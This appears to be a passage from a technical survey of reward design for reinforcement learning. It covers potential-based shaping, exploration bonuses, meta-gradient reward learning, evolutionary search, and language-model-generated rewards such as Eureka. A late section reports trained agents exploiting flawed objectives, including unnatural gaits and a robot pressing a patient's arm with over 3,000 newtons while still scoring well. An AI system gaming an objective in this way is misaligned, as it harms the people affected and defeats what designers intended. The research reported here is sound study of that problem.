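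Lidayan and colleagues proved that adding F never changes which learning algorithm is best on average for a given prior, and that no other form of bonus has this property in every environment. This helps a designer who is training the learning algorithm itself. In one test, an outer program trained a network to play two machines that paid out with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9, with ten plays per game. A direct bonus for replaying the first machine to pay out made the network keep playing bad machines. Using the count of those replays as a potential instead sped up training and did no lasting harm.

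Designers more often want a guarantee about the policy an ordinary learner ends up with. This guarantee requires a potential that has an upper limit and never falls during training. Episodes must also have equal length, or the agent must receive any remaining bonus when an episode ends early. Then, for any ε > 0, after some point in training the policy that maximises the shaped reward scores less than ε below the best policy on the objective. This is because potentials within an episode cancel, so the total bonus depends on the policy only through the last potential. Once the potential has almost stopped rising, no policy can gain much from it. The theorem doesn't specify how long this takes.

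One example has 100 levers, one of which gives a reward of 10, and a discount factor γ of 0.9. The potential is the number of different levers the agent has tried. Once it has tried them all, the bonus F is 0.9 × 100 − 100 = −10 on every step, whatever the agent does, so it no longer affects the agent's choices. In 32 runs, agents with this bonus tried more levers than agents without one and still settled on the correct lever. Agents with a bonus for varying their recent pulls kept switching away from it.

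In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, a car must rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to climb out. Rewarding the car for its distance from the bottom led it to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus. Using that distance as an ordinary potential removed the bad incentive but didn't help the car learn. A smoothed version of the greatest distance so far, which never falls, helped it reach the goal sooner.

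They also rebuilt the curiosity bonus in this form. The Q-learner in the row of eight states then found the reward faster and did not get stuck watching. But they set part of the potential by hand, at 0 in the starting state, 1 in the next three and 3 in the last four, so it guided the learner towards the reward. The test shows that the new form stops the learner from getting stuck, but it is weaker evidence that the bonus would help the learner explore well elsewhere.

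The protection can be slight for a bounded agent. Lidayan and colleagues show that a learner that plans optimally over only the next k steps loses at most 2γᵏ(φ_max + R_max γ/(1 − γ)) compared with a Bayes-optimal one, where φ_max and R_max are the largest absolute values of the potential and the reward. With the values from the lever example, the bound is about 2 for k = 50. For k = 10 it is about 132, more than the 100 that even a perfect agent could earn, so it is useless at that horizon. An agent that can't remember may also need a persistent bonus, which the conditions on the potential rule out.

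### Side effects in trained agents

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues measured how bonuses change behaviour in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds in which the agent earns reward only at the end of a successful episode. They tested a count-based bonus, the 2017 curiosity bonus and a bonus for acting more randomly. They also combined each bonus with a correction designed to leave the optimal policy unchanged. They ran each combination of bonus and map ten times, for about 20 million steps per run. Agents could learn most of the maps without a bonus, so the researchers could compare behaviour with and without one.

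The benefit depended on the map. In a small world with a key and a locked door, agents without a bonus failed in two of ten runs, while those with the count or curiosity bonus always succeeded. In a larger version, only agents with the count bonus succeeded, in four runs without the correction and in six with it. In a world of four connected rooms, all three uncorrected bonuses lowered the average reward.

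The researchers also compared how much time the trained agents spent in each cell, on a scale from 0 for identical behaviour to 2 for no overlap. On the four maps that agents could learn without a bonus, agents trained with uncorrected bonuses differed from the no-bonus agents by 0.27 to 0.99. The correction reduced the difference in only five of the twelve combinations of bonus and map. A difference isn't necessarily harmful, since an agent can reach a goal by several routes and some of the no-bonus agents had failed.

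### Adapting the weight of the bonus

The weight given to a bonus matters a great deal. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues tuned it by hand for each map, and chose a curiosity weight of 0.1 in the small key-and-door world and 0.000001 in one with a red and a blue door.

Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small network to set the weight of the curiosity bonus separately for each state. The network raises the weight where a larger bonus tends to precede more task reward, and lowers it elsewhere. They compared this with fixed weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 2 on five MiniGrid tasks, with five runs each, and report faster and steadier learning on four of them. They show the weights over time for two of those four. In both, the weights had mostly dropped to their minimum by the end, so the bonus faded once the agent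 had learned the task. The fifth task, a large empty room, showed no clear gain because the agent so rarely reached the goal that the network had nothing to learn from.

The comparison may be unfair to the fixed weights, because only the formula for the adaptive method multiplies the bonus by a further 0.001. If the experiments followed the formulas, the fixed-weight agents received bonuses at least fifty times as large, and much of the improvement could come from using a smaller bonus.

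A correlation can also give the network a misleading signal, since states near the goal precede high reward whether or not exploring there is useful. Nguyen and Nguyen chose correlation because it takes little compute. The alternative, which takes more, is to calculate how changing the agent's reward would alter its learning, and through that its score on the objective.

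## Learning the reward by gradient ascent

A designer who tries out rewards one at a time learns only how well each one scored. The meta-gradient, which is the derivative of the designer's objective with respect to the parameters of the agent's reward, also gives the direction in which to change those parameters to improve the reward. A program that can compute the meta-gradient can start from any reward and improve it in small steps.

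The program has two nested loops. In the inner loop, the agent improves its policy on the agent reward. In the outer loop, the program adjusts the agent reward so that the resulting policy does better on the objective. Problems of this form are known as bilevel optimisation. *From Data to Rewards* (2025) traces them to an economic model that von Stackelberg published in 1934, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. Here the leader chooses a reward and the follower responds with a policy, so choosing a good reward requires anticipating what the follower will learn.

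### The chain rule with two actions

Let θ be the parameters of the agent's policy and η the parameters of its reward. The inner loop takes a step of size α uphill on the agent's own expected return, J_A:

θ′ = θ + α ∇_θ J_A(θ, η)

The objective return J_O depends on the reward only through the policy that results from it. The chain rule therefore gives

dJ_O/dη = (dJ_O/dθ′) · (∂θ′/∂η)

The first factor measures how the designer's score changes with the policy, and the second measures how the policy would have changed if the reward had been slightly different.

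Suppose an agent chooses between actions A and B. It picks A with probability σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and θ starts at 0, so both actions are equally likely at first. The objective is 1 for A and 0 for B. The agent's reward is η for A and 0 for B, and η also starts at 0.

The agent's expected return is ησ(θ). The slope of σ at 0 is 0.25, so an inner step of size 1 from θ = 0 gives θ′ = 0.25η, and ∂θ′/∂η is 0.25. The objective return is σ(θ′), and its slope with respect to θ′ is also 0.25 at η = 0, where θ′ = 0. The meta-gradient, the derivative of the objective return with respect to η, is therefore 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 at that point.

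An outer step of size 4 raises η to 0.25. The next inner step moves θ to 0.0625, which raises the probability of A from 0.5 to about 0.516.

An agent rewarded with the objective itself would have reached about 0.562 after a single inner step. Learning the reward is unnecessary in this problem because the objective already rewards the right action immediately. It can help when the objective's feedback is delayed or when a limited learner handles the objective badly. The meta-gradient here also stays positive however large η becomes, so the reward would keep growing forever. Practical methods usually limit the reward to a fixed range, often between −1 and 1.

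### Differentiating through a planner

*Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) introduced PGRD (policy gradient for reward design), which improves a planner's reward function while the planner is running.

When a planner's model and depth are fixed, its reward determines what it does, so the reward parameters are in effect policy parameters. But a planner that always takes the action with the highest planned return is hard to differentiate, because a small change in the reward either has no effect on its choice or switches it to a different action. PGRD's planner therefore picks action a with probability μ(a) proportional to e^(τQ(a)), where Q(a) is the planned return and τ sets how strongly the planner favours the best action.

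On each step of the agent's life, PGRD does the following:

1. It plans with the current reward, and works out how each Q(a) would change with each reward parameter.
2. It draws an action and computes which change to the reward would have made that action more likely.
3. It adds this change to a running record, in which older entries fade by a factor β per step.
4. When an objective reward r arrives, it moves the reward parameters along the record by an amount proportional to r.

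The derivative in the first step looks hard to compute, because a whole planning procedure lies between the reward and the action. But it follows the same recursion as planning itself:

∇Q_d(s, a) = ∇R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) ∇Q_{d−1}(s′, b*)

Here T is the model's probability of reaching s′, and b* is the best action in s′ according to the plan. The planner can therefore compute the derivatives as it builds the plan.

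Suppose the chess program is equally likely to play either of two moves, and only the first leads to a queen capture two moves later. With γ = 0.99, a small increase in the capture bonus raises the planned return of the first move by 0.98 times that increase and leaves the other unchanged. The record shifts towards a larger bonus if the program plays the first move and towards a smaller one if it plays the second. When the program wins, the bonus moves in the direction the record then points.

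The factor β limits how far back the credit for a win can reach. A low β makes PGRD favour rewards that bring benefits quickly, while a β close to 1 brings the estimate close to the true gradient but makes it noisier. Sorg and colleagues proved that, with a fixed model and steps that shrink at a suitable rate, PGRD converges to a point that is typically a local optimum, meaning that no small change to the reward would improve it, though a very different reward might score higher.

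### Tests of PGRD

Sorg and colleagues returned to the three-by-three grid with the moving worm. In this version, food is never more than six steps away, so the reward doesn't need to compensate for limited planning when the agent plans six steps ahead. Each agent started with the objective as its reward and learned its model as it acted. They averaged the results over 130 runs of 5,000 steps.

Agents that adjusted their reward beat those that kept the designer's objective as their reward at every planning depth below 6. With a separate reward for every combination of situation and action, agents of all depths approached the best possible score. Another version of the reward had four parameters, two of which were weights on how recently the agent had visited a place or acted there. With this version, agents of depth 3 to 5 reached the best score sooner, but those of depth 0 to 2 never reached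 it. Searching a smaller set of rewards is faster, but the set may not contain a good enough one.

In a second test, the agents planned with a model that left out the walls between the corridors. They still reached the best score eventually, because a separate reward for every situation and action can cancel any error in a model. But learning took more than ten times as long, and the deeper an agent planned, the slower it learned. An agent that ignored the model learned fastest. The researchers also had to stop using the objective as the starting reward, because it made these agents explore so badly that PGRD had little to learn from.

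PGRD also improved agents that could see the worm only when standing on it, and planners for the Acrobot arm. However, for each planning depth in the first test, the researchers tried many step sizes and values of β and reported the best result. Tuning the method therefore took many lifetimes, although an agent can improve its reward within one.

### Learning a bonus from the screen

Sorg used the same gradient method for the general rewards in Othello. In all these tests, people had chosen the features, such as squares on the board or time since the last visit. *Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Guo, Singh and colleagues, 2016) replaced the features with a neural network that reads the last four screens of an Atari game and outputs a bonus for each action. The agent planned with UCT, a sampling planner, and used the game emulator as a perfect model.

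At first, PGRD could make the network's parameters diverge, because its gradient estimates were too noisy. To see where such noise comes from, suppose that in the two-action example A gives an objective reward of 101 and B gives 100. The estimate multiplies the reward by 0.5 after A and by −0.5 after B, giving 50.5 or −50. The average, 0.25, is correct, but each estimate is far off. Subtracting a baseline of 100.5 from the reward first makes both estimates 0.25. A baseline that doesn't depend on the action never changes the average, because the multipliers average to zero. Guo and colleagues used the running average of the objective reward as their baseline.

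The bonus, trained for up to 5,000 games, significantly improved the planner's score in 18 of the 25 Atari titles tested. In Q*Bert, where the player hops around a pyramid, the average score rose from 2,706 to 47,599. A player who jumps off the pyramid falls for many steps before losing a life, and the network had learned to penalise the jump itself.

Computing the bonus raised the time per decision from 200 to 300 milliseconds. To account for this, the researchers also tested two planners without the bonus. One looked twice as far ahead and the other sampled twice as many futures, and both took slightly more than 300 milliseconds. The planner with the bonus outscored the better of these two in 15 of the 18 games. One exception was Asterix, where it scored 60,353 points and the deeper planner scored 99,728.

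This is a fair comparison of time per decision, but it doesn't count training. As in the Othello comparison by Bratman and colleagues, the planners without a bonus learned nothing from earlier games.

### Differentiating through a learning step

A planner responds to a new reward immediately, but a learner must first update its policy. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, by Zheng, Oh and Singh, extended the approach to learners. The agent receives the objective reward plus λ times a learned reward r_η, which a neural network computes from the situation and the action.

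The agent first plays an episode and updates its policy. For an action a_t taken in state s_t, the update is

θ′ = θ + α G ∇_θ log π(a_t | s_t)

where π is the policy and G is the discounted total of both rewards from that step on. An action followed by a large total becomes more likely. The learned rewards enter G as a simple sum, so the effect of η on the new policy is

∂θ′/∂η = αλ Σ_i γ^(i−t) ∇_η r_η(s_i, a_i) ∇_θ log π(a_t | s_t)

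where i runs over the steps from t to the end of the episode. The program multiplies this by the gradient of the objective at the new policy, as in the two-action example, and moves η accordingly.

Strictly, the second factor requires a fresh episode played with the new policy. To save experience, Zheng, Oh and Singh reuse the old episode and correct for the difference by giving more weight to actions the new policy would take more often. They therefore judge an update by the same data that produced it. *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a meta-gradient to set a coefficient in the learner's update rule rather than a reward, and it scores the updated policy on a separate batch.

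On 15 Atari games, agents with the learned reward scored higher than agents with the objective alone in every game, and by more than 10 per cent in nine. But the researchers tried 24 combinations of settings for the learned reward and reported the best, while the agents with the objective alone kept their default settings. Each setting was run only five times, so some of the smaller gains could be luck.

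Their tests on five simulated robots avoid this problem by using one setting throughout. They also made the objective harder to learn from by giving it out only once every 20 steps. The learned reward significantly improved performance on four of the robots and worsened it on the fifth, a four-legged one called Ant. In a further test, the agents never received the objective and learned only from r_η. Three of the five did about as well as with both rewards, one did worse and one did better. The network had thus captured most of what the agents could learn from the objective, and it provided this on every step.

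The method's weakness is that it measures a reward's effect after only one update. In Fish-or-Bait, an agent must go without eating its worms for thousands of steps before fishing becomes worthwhile. Over a single update, eating a worm raises the score but carrying it away doesn't, so the meta-gradient would tend to raise the reward for eating worms, even though the best reward for an agent with a long lifetime penalises it.

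### Rewards learned over many lifetimes

Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, gave the outer loop a much longer horizon. They simulated many lifetimes, each lasting hundreds of episodes. Every lifetime began with a new random policy and a new task, and only the reward function carried over. The outer loop maximised the objective return over the whole lifetime, including the episodes in which the agent was still learning.

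A recurrent network, which is a neural network with a memory, computed the reward from everything that had happened in the agent's lifetime so far. It could therefore reward the agent for entering a room in the first episode but not in the second.

Computing the exact meta-gradient would require backpropagating through thousands of policy updates, which is infeasible. Zheng and colleagues stopped after a small number of updates. To account for later consequences, they trained a second network to estimate the objective return over the rest of the agent's lifetime and added its estimate at the cut-off point. If the estimate is good, a reward that leads the agent to accept a lower objective return now can still get credit for what the agent gains later.

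A task called Random ABC shows why this matters. In each episode, an agent can collect one of three objects, A, B or C. Their values stay fixed within a lifetime but vary between lifetimes, with A between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. An agent that always takes C averages 0.25 per episode. One that tries A and C once each and then always takes the better one averages about 0.40 per episode after those trials. But A's average value is 0, so an outer loop that scores single episodes would discourage trying it.

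With the learned reward, agents tried A and C in turn, settled on the better one and avoided B. When Zheng and colleagues scored single episodes instead of lifetimes, the results got worse in this task and two others. Without access to the history, the reward network did badly in all four of their tasks.

In another task, the agent had to find a hidden goal that stayed in one place for 200 episodes. The learned reward encouraged it to visit new places until it found the goal, and to go straight there afterwards. Count and curiosity bonuses also encouraged the search, but later interfered with returning to the goal. In a version of the ABC task where A and C swapped values every 250 episodes, the learned reward began to penalise the agent's favourite object a few episodes before the swap. This made the agent's choices more random, so it adapted faster to the change.

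These agents benefited from what the reward network had learned in earlier lifetimes, while agents trained on the objective started from scratch. A fairer comparison is with a policy that also carries knowledge from one lifetime to the next. Zheng and colleagues tested RL², a recurrent network trained to do well over a whole lifetime, and it did better than the learned reward. RL² could already move around the grid at the start of each lifetime, whereas an agent with only a learned reward had to learn how each time.

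The ranking changed when the researchers altered the agent. When they swapped left with right and up with down, the transferred policies did poorly. The learned reward still worked because it depended on where the agent went, not on which action took it there. It also worked for agents with extra diagonal moves and for Q-learners, although the outer loop had trained it on a different kind of learner. Booth and colleagues had found that rewards often fail to transfer between learners. The transfer tests described here covered a single small grid, so they show only that such transfer can happen.

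### Correcting a designer's heuristic

In many projects, a designer already has an objective and a hunch about what would help, such as a bonus for getting closer to the goal. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, used the outer loop to decide how far to trust the hunch. Their agent reward is

φ₁(s, a) + φ₂(s) × objective reward + φ₃(s) × heuristic reward

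and the outer loop adjusts all three functions to maximise the objective. If the heuristic does harm in some state, the loop can set its weight there to zero or below. The loop also chooses the agent's discount factor and pays a small penalty for a high one. This favours rewards that work for a short-sighted learner, which are rewards that arrive soon after the action that earned them.

Their method, BARFI, lets the inner loop run until the policy stops changing, and doesn't need a record of how it got there. At that point the inner update is zero, and it must still be zero at the slightly different policy that a slightly different reward would produce. As an invented example, suppose the inner update is 0.25η − 0.5θ. The learner stops when this is zero, at θ = 0.5η, so raising η by 0.01 moves the final policy by 0.005. In general, if H is the derivative of the update with respect to the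 policy and K its derivative with respect to the reward, then

dθ/dη = −H⁻¹K

which is −0.25/(−0.5) = 0.5 in the example.

For a large network, H is a huge matrix, so BARFI approximates the effect of its inverse without storing the matrix. Time and memory then grow only in proportion to the number of parameters. Gupta and colleagues also built a version that stores every inner update and passes the gradient back through all of them. They advise against it because the time and memory it needed rose with the number of updates.

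"Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization" compared BARFI with two simpler ways of using a heuristic. One adds the heuristic to the objective. The other treats it as a potential and adds the difference between its values at successive steps. The tests included CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart and a perfect score is 500, and Mountain Car, where the highest score is 1.

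| Task and what the heuristic favours | Added to the objective | Used like a potential | BARFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, actions of a good policy | 498.9 | 9.0 | 487.2 |
| CartPole, actions of a bad policy | 9.0 | 500.0 | 475.5 |
| Mountain Car, actions of a good policy | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Mountain Car, high speed | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

BARFI did well in all four cases, though its score suffered slightly when the heuristic was good. The comparison doesn't include an agent trained on the objective alone, which a designer who distrusted the heuristic would use.

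The potential-like results are less damning than they look. Ng and colleagues' theorem is about potentials over states, so it doesn't cover these heuristics, which also depend on the agent's action. When the differences cancel over an episode, the agent is left with the negative of the bonus for the action it just took, so it learns to avoid the actions the heuristic favours. This explains why, in CartPole, a good heuristic ruined the agent's performance and a bad one gave a perfect score.

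An ordinary potential leaves only −Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state and so works like a baseline. Gupta and colleagues proved that such shaping doesn't change the average policy-gradient update, though it can make individual updates noisier. Similarly, Wiewiora showed that shaping in Q-learning is equivalent to changing the starting values.

BARFI relies on the inner loop converging to a single policy. When several policies are equally good under a reward, the outer score depends on which one the learner reaches. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) handles this by assuming a rule that selects one of the optimal policies.

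### When the agent never scores

If the objective in the two-action example were zero for both actions, the meta-gradient would be zero, and the reward would never change. The same happens in a large maze if the agent never reaches the goal. A learned reward could guide it there, but the outer loop has no data to learn one from.

Cho and Tran (2026) proved in *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* that the policy gradient shrinks to zero as rewards become rarer. Their method uses a fixed set of intrinsic rewards that encourage the agent to explore widely. The program copies the current policy once for each reward, updates each copy a few times on its reward, and then scores the copies on the objective. If any copy finds the goal, the program passes the gradient back through that copy's updates to the original policy. This is the same chain rule, but it adjusts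 the agent's starting policy instead of the reward.

The intrinsic rewards need not be highest where the objective is highest. Suppose a policy is a single number, the objective is highest at 0, and the intrinsic reward is highest at −2. If each update moves the policy a fifth of the remaining distance to −2, the outer loop finds the starting point, about 4.1, from which five updates bring the policy to 0.

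Cho and Tran report that their method scores better with less experience than other exploration methods, in both grid worlds and continuous tasks. But each outer step requires many batches of experience. With four intrinsic rewards and five updates, the program collects 24 batches before it changes the original policy once. Devidze's agent instead learns its own shaping reward and also receives an exploration bonus, so that it has something to pursue before it first succeeds.

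An outer loop can also work without differentiating through the learner. In *InterReal*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to pick up and push boxes by imitating recorded human movements. The robot's reward was a weighted sum of many hand-designed terms, such as matching the recorded joint positions and keeping the right contact with the box. A second reinforcement learner observed the robot's tracking errors and adjusted the weights during training, so that balance, for instance, could count for more early in a lift. Liang and colleagues report that this produced better policies than fixed weights. Evolutionary algorithms and language models search for rewards without using any gradient on the reward.

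All these outer loops need an objective that a program can compute repeatedly. Tracking error, game scores and distance covered qualify, but the racing etiquette that Sony's developers wanted does not.

An incomplete objective is especially dangerous when the outer loop can override the designer's heuristics. In one of Gupta and colleagues' tests, a simulated running robot had distance as its objective and a penalty for effort as its heuristic. When they made the penalty four times as large, agents whose reward was simply the objective plus the penalty failed to learn, while BARFI still learned to run. That is the right result if distance is all the designer wants. But if the designer also cared about wear on the joints and had expressed this only through the heuristic, the outer loop would still have reduced the penalty's weight because it limited distance.

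## Searching for reward functions with evolutionary algorithms and language models

A program can compute a meta-gradient only if it can differentiate through the agent's learning or planning. Even then, the gradient can only adjust numbers in the reward, so it cannot add a new rule to a reward written as code. A designer facing either limit can search by trial and error instead. The search program proposes several rewards, trains an agent on each, scores the agents on the designer's objective, keeps the best rewards and varies them to make the next batch.

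Genetic algorithms, which John Holland developed in the 1960s and 1970s, are one way to search for a reward function. Mitchell and Forrest (1993) describe the basic loop in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*. The program starts with a random population of candidates, measures the fitness of each, and lets the fitter ones have more offspring. Crossover combines parts of two parents, and mutation randomly changes some of the values. In Hungry-Thirsty, for example, a reward is a list of four numbers. An offspring could take the first two from one parent and the last two from the other, and a mutation might then raise the third by 0.1.

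The amount of computation depends on the number of candidates times the number of training runs for each. A search with ten generations of 20 candidates that trains each candidate five times to average out luck needs 1,000 training runs. If each run takes an hour, one computer will need about six weeks. Candidates in the same generation don't depend on each other, so 100 computers could finish in ten hours.

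The computation needed to try every combination of values grows quickly. In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis tested 54,000 reward functions for a small grid world with two boxes of food, even though the reward depended only on the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes.

### Inherited goals in a simulated world

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, simulated a population of agents that inherit their reward functions. As Mitchell and Forrest describe the model, the agents move around a grid with food, predators and hiding places, and each has two small neural networks. The evaluation network scores how good the agent's situation is, and the action network chooses the next move. An agent inherits the weights of both networks, but learning changes only the action network.

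The reward is the change in the evaluation from one step to the next. If the inherited weights give 0.4 for being far from food and 0.7 for being near it, a step from far to near earns 0.3, and the agent becomes more likely to make that move again. This reward has the form of potential-based shaping without discounting, so the rewards along a path would largely cancel for an agent that added them up. These agents learn only from the latest change, so the cancellation doesn't affect them.

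Agents in the model reproduce when they have eaten enough to store the energy for it, and there is no formula for fitness. Their offspring inherit their weights with some mutations.

Ackley and Littman compared how long different populations survived. Those that both learned and evolved survived longest. Those that only learned survived nearly as long, and those that only evolved died out much sooner.

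In early generations, the weights that made nearness to food rewarding stayed much the same across the population, while the starting weights of the action network varied. Later, the reward weights varied and the starting action weights stayed much the same, because agents were born with a tendency to approach food and no longer needed a reward to teach them. Ackley and Littman saw this as a form of the Baldwin effect, in which learning a useful behaviour keeps animals alive until evolution makes the behaviour inborn.

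In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the original paper's world, partly because that paper gave no learning rates or statistical tests. They ran 4,000 trials of each type of agent and stopped each trial after 2,000 steps.

| Agents | Average survival in steps |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
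| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed random weights | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

The results for learning and evolution fall in the same order as in the original experiment. Evolution alone did worse than random movement, perhaps because 2,000 steps leave little time for selection to work. Adding evolution to learning increased survival by only about 60 steps. This is weak evidence that the evolved rewards helped, because the agents also inherited their starting behaviour. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo made a larger difference by replacing the neural networks with short lists of rules. With these rules, agents that only learned survived for 1,149 steps on average.

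An inherited reward can also work against evolution. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008), in *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure*, simulated agents that decide when to mate. When the reward was based on energy, learning made the agents mate less. Adding a separate reward for mating solved the problem.

### Evolving programs that compute the reward

In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) evolved programs instead of lists of numbers. Each program took in facts about the agent's state and returned a reward. Niekum used genetic programming, which applies selection and variation to computer code, with a system called PushGP, whose language can express any computable function.

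Niekum looked for a reward that gives the agent a different problem, whose solution is similar but easier to learn. The search was not restricted to potential-based rewards.

Niekum tested the method on Hungry-Thirsty, where Singh and colleagues had searched a grid of possible reward values. He scored each program by how much its agents ate across different positions of the food and water. With only hunger and thirst as inputs, the evolved reward beat the best one from the earlier search, because the program could choose values between the grid points. Adding the agent's two coordinates as inputs improved the result slightly, although this larger search did worse than the smaller one until about the tenth generation. Adding two or four random inputs slowed progress relatively little.

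The paper doesn't print the evolved programs, so their inputs are the only evidence of what they could reward. The two-input program could reward or penalise combinations of hunger and thirst, as the earlier search had done by penalising thirst. The four-input program could also reward the agent for being in certain places, such as the corners, where the food and water always are.

*Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010) identifies three situations where searching for a reward function should be especially useful: when agents face a range of environments, when the environment changes, and when lifetimes are short. In each, an agent has little chance to learn everything for itself, and a reward can carry over what proved useful to earlier agents.

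### Evolving the weights in a template

Robotics researchers later used evolution to tune rewards whose form a person had already chosen. In 2019, Chiang, Faust and colleagues applied AutoRL to robots learning to navigate. The reward was a weighted sum of terms, such as distance to the goal and a penalty for collisions, and the search adjusted the weights. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) points out that evolutionary searches of this kind can change only the parameters of the template they start with. They therefore can't add a term the agent needs if the designer left it out.

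Also in 2019, Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind evolved rewards for agents playing capture the flag in the video game Quake III Arena. The objective was to win matches. Each agent learned from an internal reward based on its own weights for game events such as picking up the flag. During training, the program replaced weaker agents with copies of stronger ones and slightly altered the copied reward weights.

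This avoids starting a new training run for every candidate, but an agent that inherits a trained network also inherits what that network learned under earlier rewards. Its success therefore doesn't show that its current reward would work for an agent trained from scratch.

### Language models that write the reward

Eureka uses a large language model to propose rewards. Ma and colleagues take their definition of the problem from Singh, Lewis and Barto, but they search over computer programs, and the designer describes the task in words.

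OpenAI's language model GPT-4 receives this description and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward, and writes 16 reward functions in Python. Eureka trains an agent on each with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and scores the agents on the objective. It then sends the best reward back to GPT-4 with a report on how the agent trained with it, and GPT-4 writes 16 new versions. A search has five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, so each task took 16 × 5 × 5 = 400 training runs and all 29 tasks took 11,600. They relied on a simulator that runs on graphics processors and can speed up training by up to a thousand times.

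The report lists how each term of the reward changed during training, so the model can identify which terms the agent learned to increase. Without these details, average performance on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6 per cent. Revising rewards also worked better than just writing more of them. Two rounds of 16 rewards gave better results than 32 first attempts.

In one example, a robot hand has to turn an object to a given position. The first version of the reward was the sum of a term for correct rotation and the distance between the fingertips and the object, so it rewarded the hand for keeping its fingers away from the object. The revised version gives more reward as the fingers get closer and penalizes spinning the object too fast. The rotation, closeness and spin terms have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2.

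Ma and colleagues report that Eureka's rewards outperformed those written by experts on 83 per cent of the tasks. This figure appears to include ties, since they say in their detailed results that Eureka's rewards matched or beat the experts' on 24 of the 29 tasks. Researchers had tuned the learner's settings for the experts' rewards, which favoured the experts. But Eureka could choose the best of hundreds of candidates by the same measure used in the comparison.

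Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the experts' rewards. A few correlated negatively and still worked much better than the experts' rewards. The correlation was also lower on harder tasks, which Ma and colleagues suggest is because experts are less likely to find a near-optimal reward for those tasks. When they started the search from an expert's reward, Eureka improved on it even if it was poor. They think this suggests that people often know which quantities matter but not how to combine them.

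Eureka still needs someone to define a score for success, which *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) calls a serious limitation. Ma and colleagues tried replacing the score with a person's written comments while teaching a simulated humanoid to run. In a trial with 20 people, a large majority preferred the resulting gait to that of an agent trained with Eureka's best score-based reward, although it was slightly slower. The score had left out some of what people wanted in a running gait.

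### Later methods and a common test

Many successors to Eureka change how the search chooses rewards to revise. *REvolve* (2025) keeps a population of rewards and combines them by crossover. *RF-Agent* (2026) arranges rewards in a tree and uses the sampling method UCT to choose which to revise. *R^2E* (2026) assigns different roles to the language model and runs them in parallel. *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) replaces fixed rules for choosing candidates with an agent that directs the search.

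The size of these searches varies widely. *MLREF* (2026) allows its comparison methods 80 training runs, the size of one Eureka search. *Beyond Scripted Search* allows 72 or 128 reward evaluations, depending on the task. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) pairs a Eureka-style search with a much newer model, GPT-6 Astra, but allows only two rounds of two candidates. Results against such a small search are weak evidence of how Eureka would perform at its original size.

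*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, compares six methods with equal training budgets. Each method's full search used 40 training runs. In one round of Eureka on a task where a robot arm presses a button, agents trained with eight different rewards had success rates ranging from 0 to 89 per cent.

REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks, and no other method was consistently better than the rest. The researchers also tested 30 individual design choices, and only four clearly helped. Two of these were giving the language model a summary of the feedback and keeping the version of the agent that scored highest on its own reward during training. Later rounds brought smaller gains, probably because most rewards were weighted sums and the language model mainly adjusted the weights.

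The researchers then made five simple changes to RDA, an existing method that shows images of the agent's behaviour to a model, which judges whether the agent completed the task. RDA doesn't use the objective score. In the overall ranking, the improved method beat all the earlier methods except REvolve, and a version that used the objective score came first. The researchers had developed their changes on only four tasks, but the ranking stayed the same when they left those tasks out.

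### High scores for the wrong behaviour

Two of the researchers also watched recordings of the trained agents and judged whether each agent had completed the task and whether it had done so naturally. On walking and crawling tasks for a simulated humanoid, nine of 67 agents earned more than 75 per cent of the available score, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. These policies scored about as well, so the objective was at fault as well as the rewards the search had found.

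In another task, a robot had to scratch a patient's itch. One agent at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms, yet scored well because the objective didn't penalise enough of the harm. Two raters are too few to settle what counts as natural walking, but this failure doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.

Judging the agent from images may not solve this. People's ratings of whether the agent had succeeded correlated with the score at 0.78 on tasks with a robot arm, but at only 0.36 on tasks where a robot assists a patient, partly because contact force is hard to see. The researchers expect a model given only images to have the same difficulty, and recommend giving it the relevant measurements.

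### Fitting one learner too closely

A search can also find a reward that works well only with the learning algorithm and settings used to test it. Ma and colleagues used the same version of PPO throughout, with fixed settings for each task. They acknowledge that a reward can perform very differently with another algorithm or other settings.

People who tune rewards by hand can also overfit them to one learner, as most of the experts in Booth and colleagues' trial did. According to Ma and colleagues, Booth's team also found that 92 per cent of researchers and practitioners design rewards by manual trial and error, and 89 per cent consider the results suboptimal. An automated search may find a better reward for the chosen learner, but it tests many more candidates on that learner, so it can overfit more.

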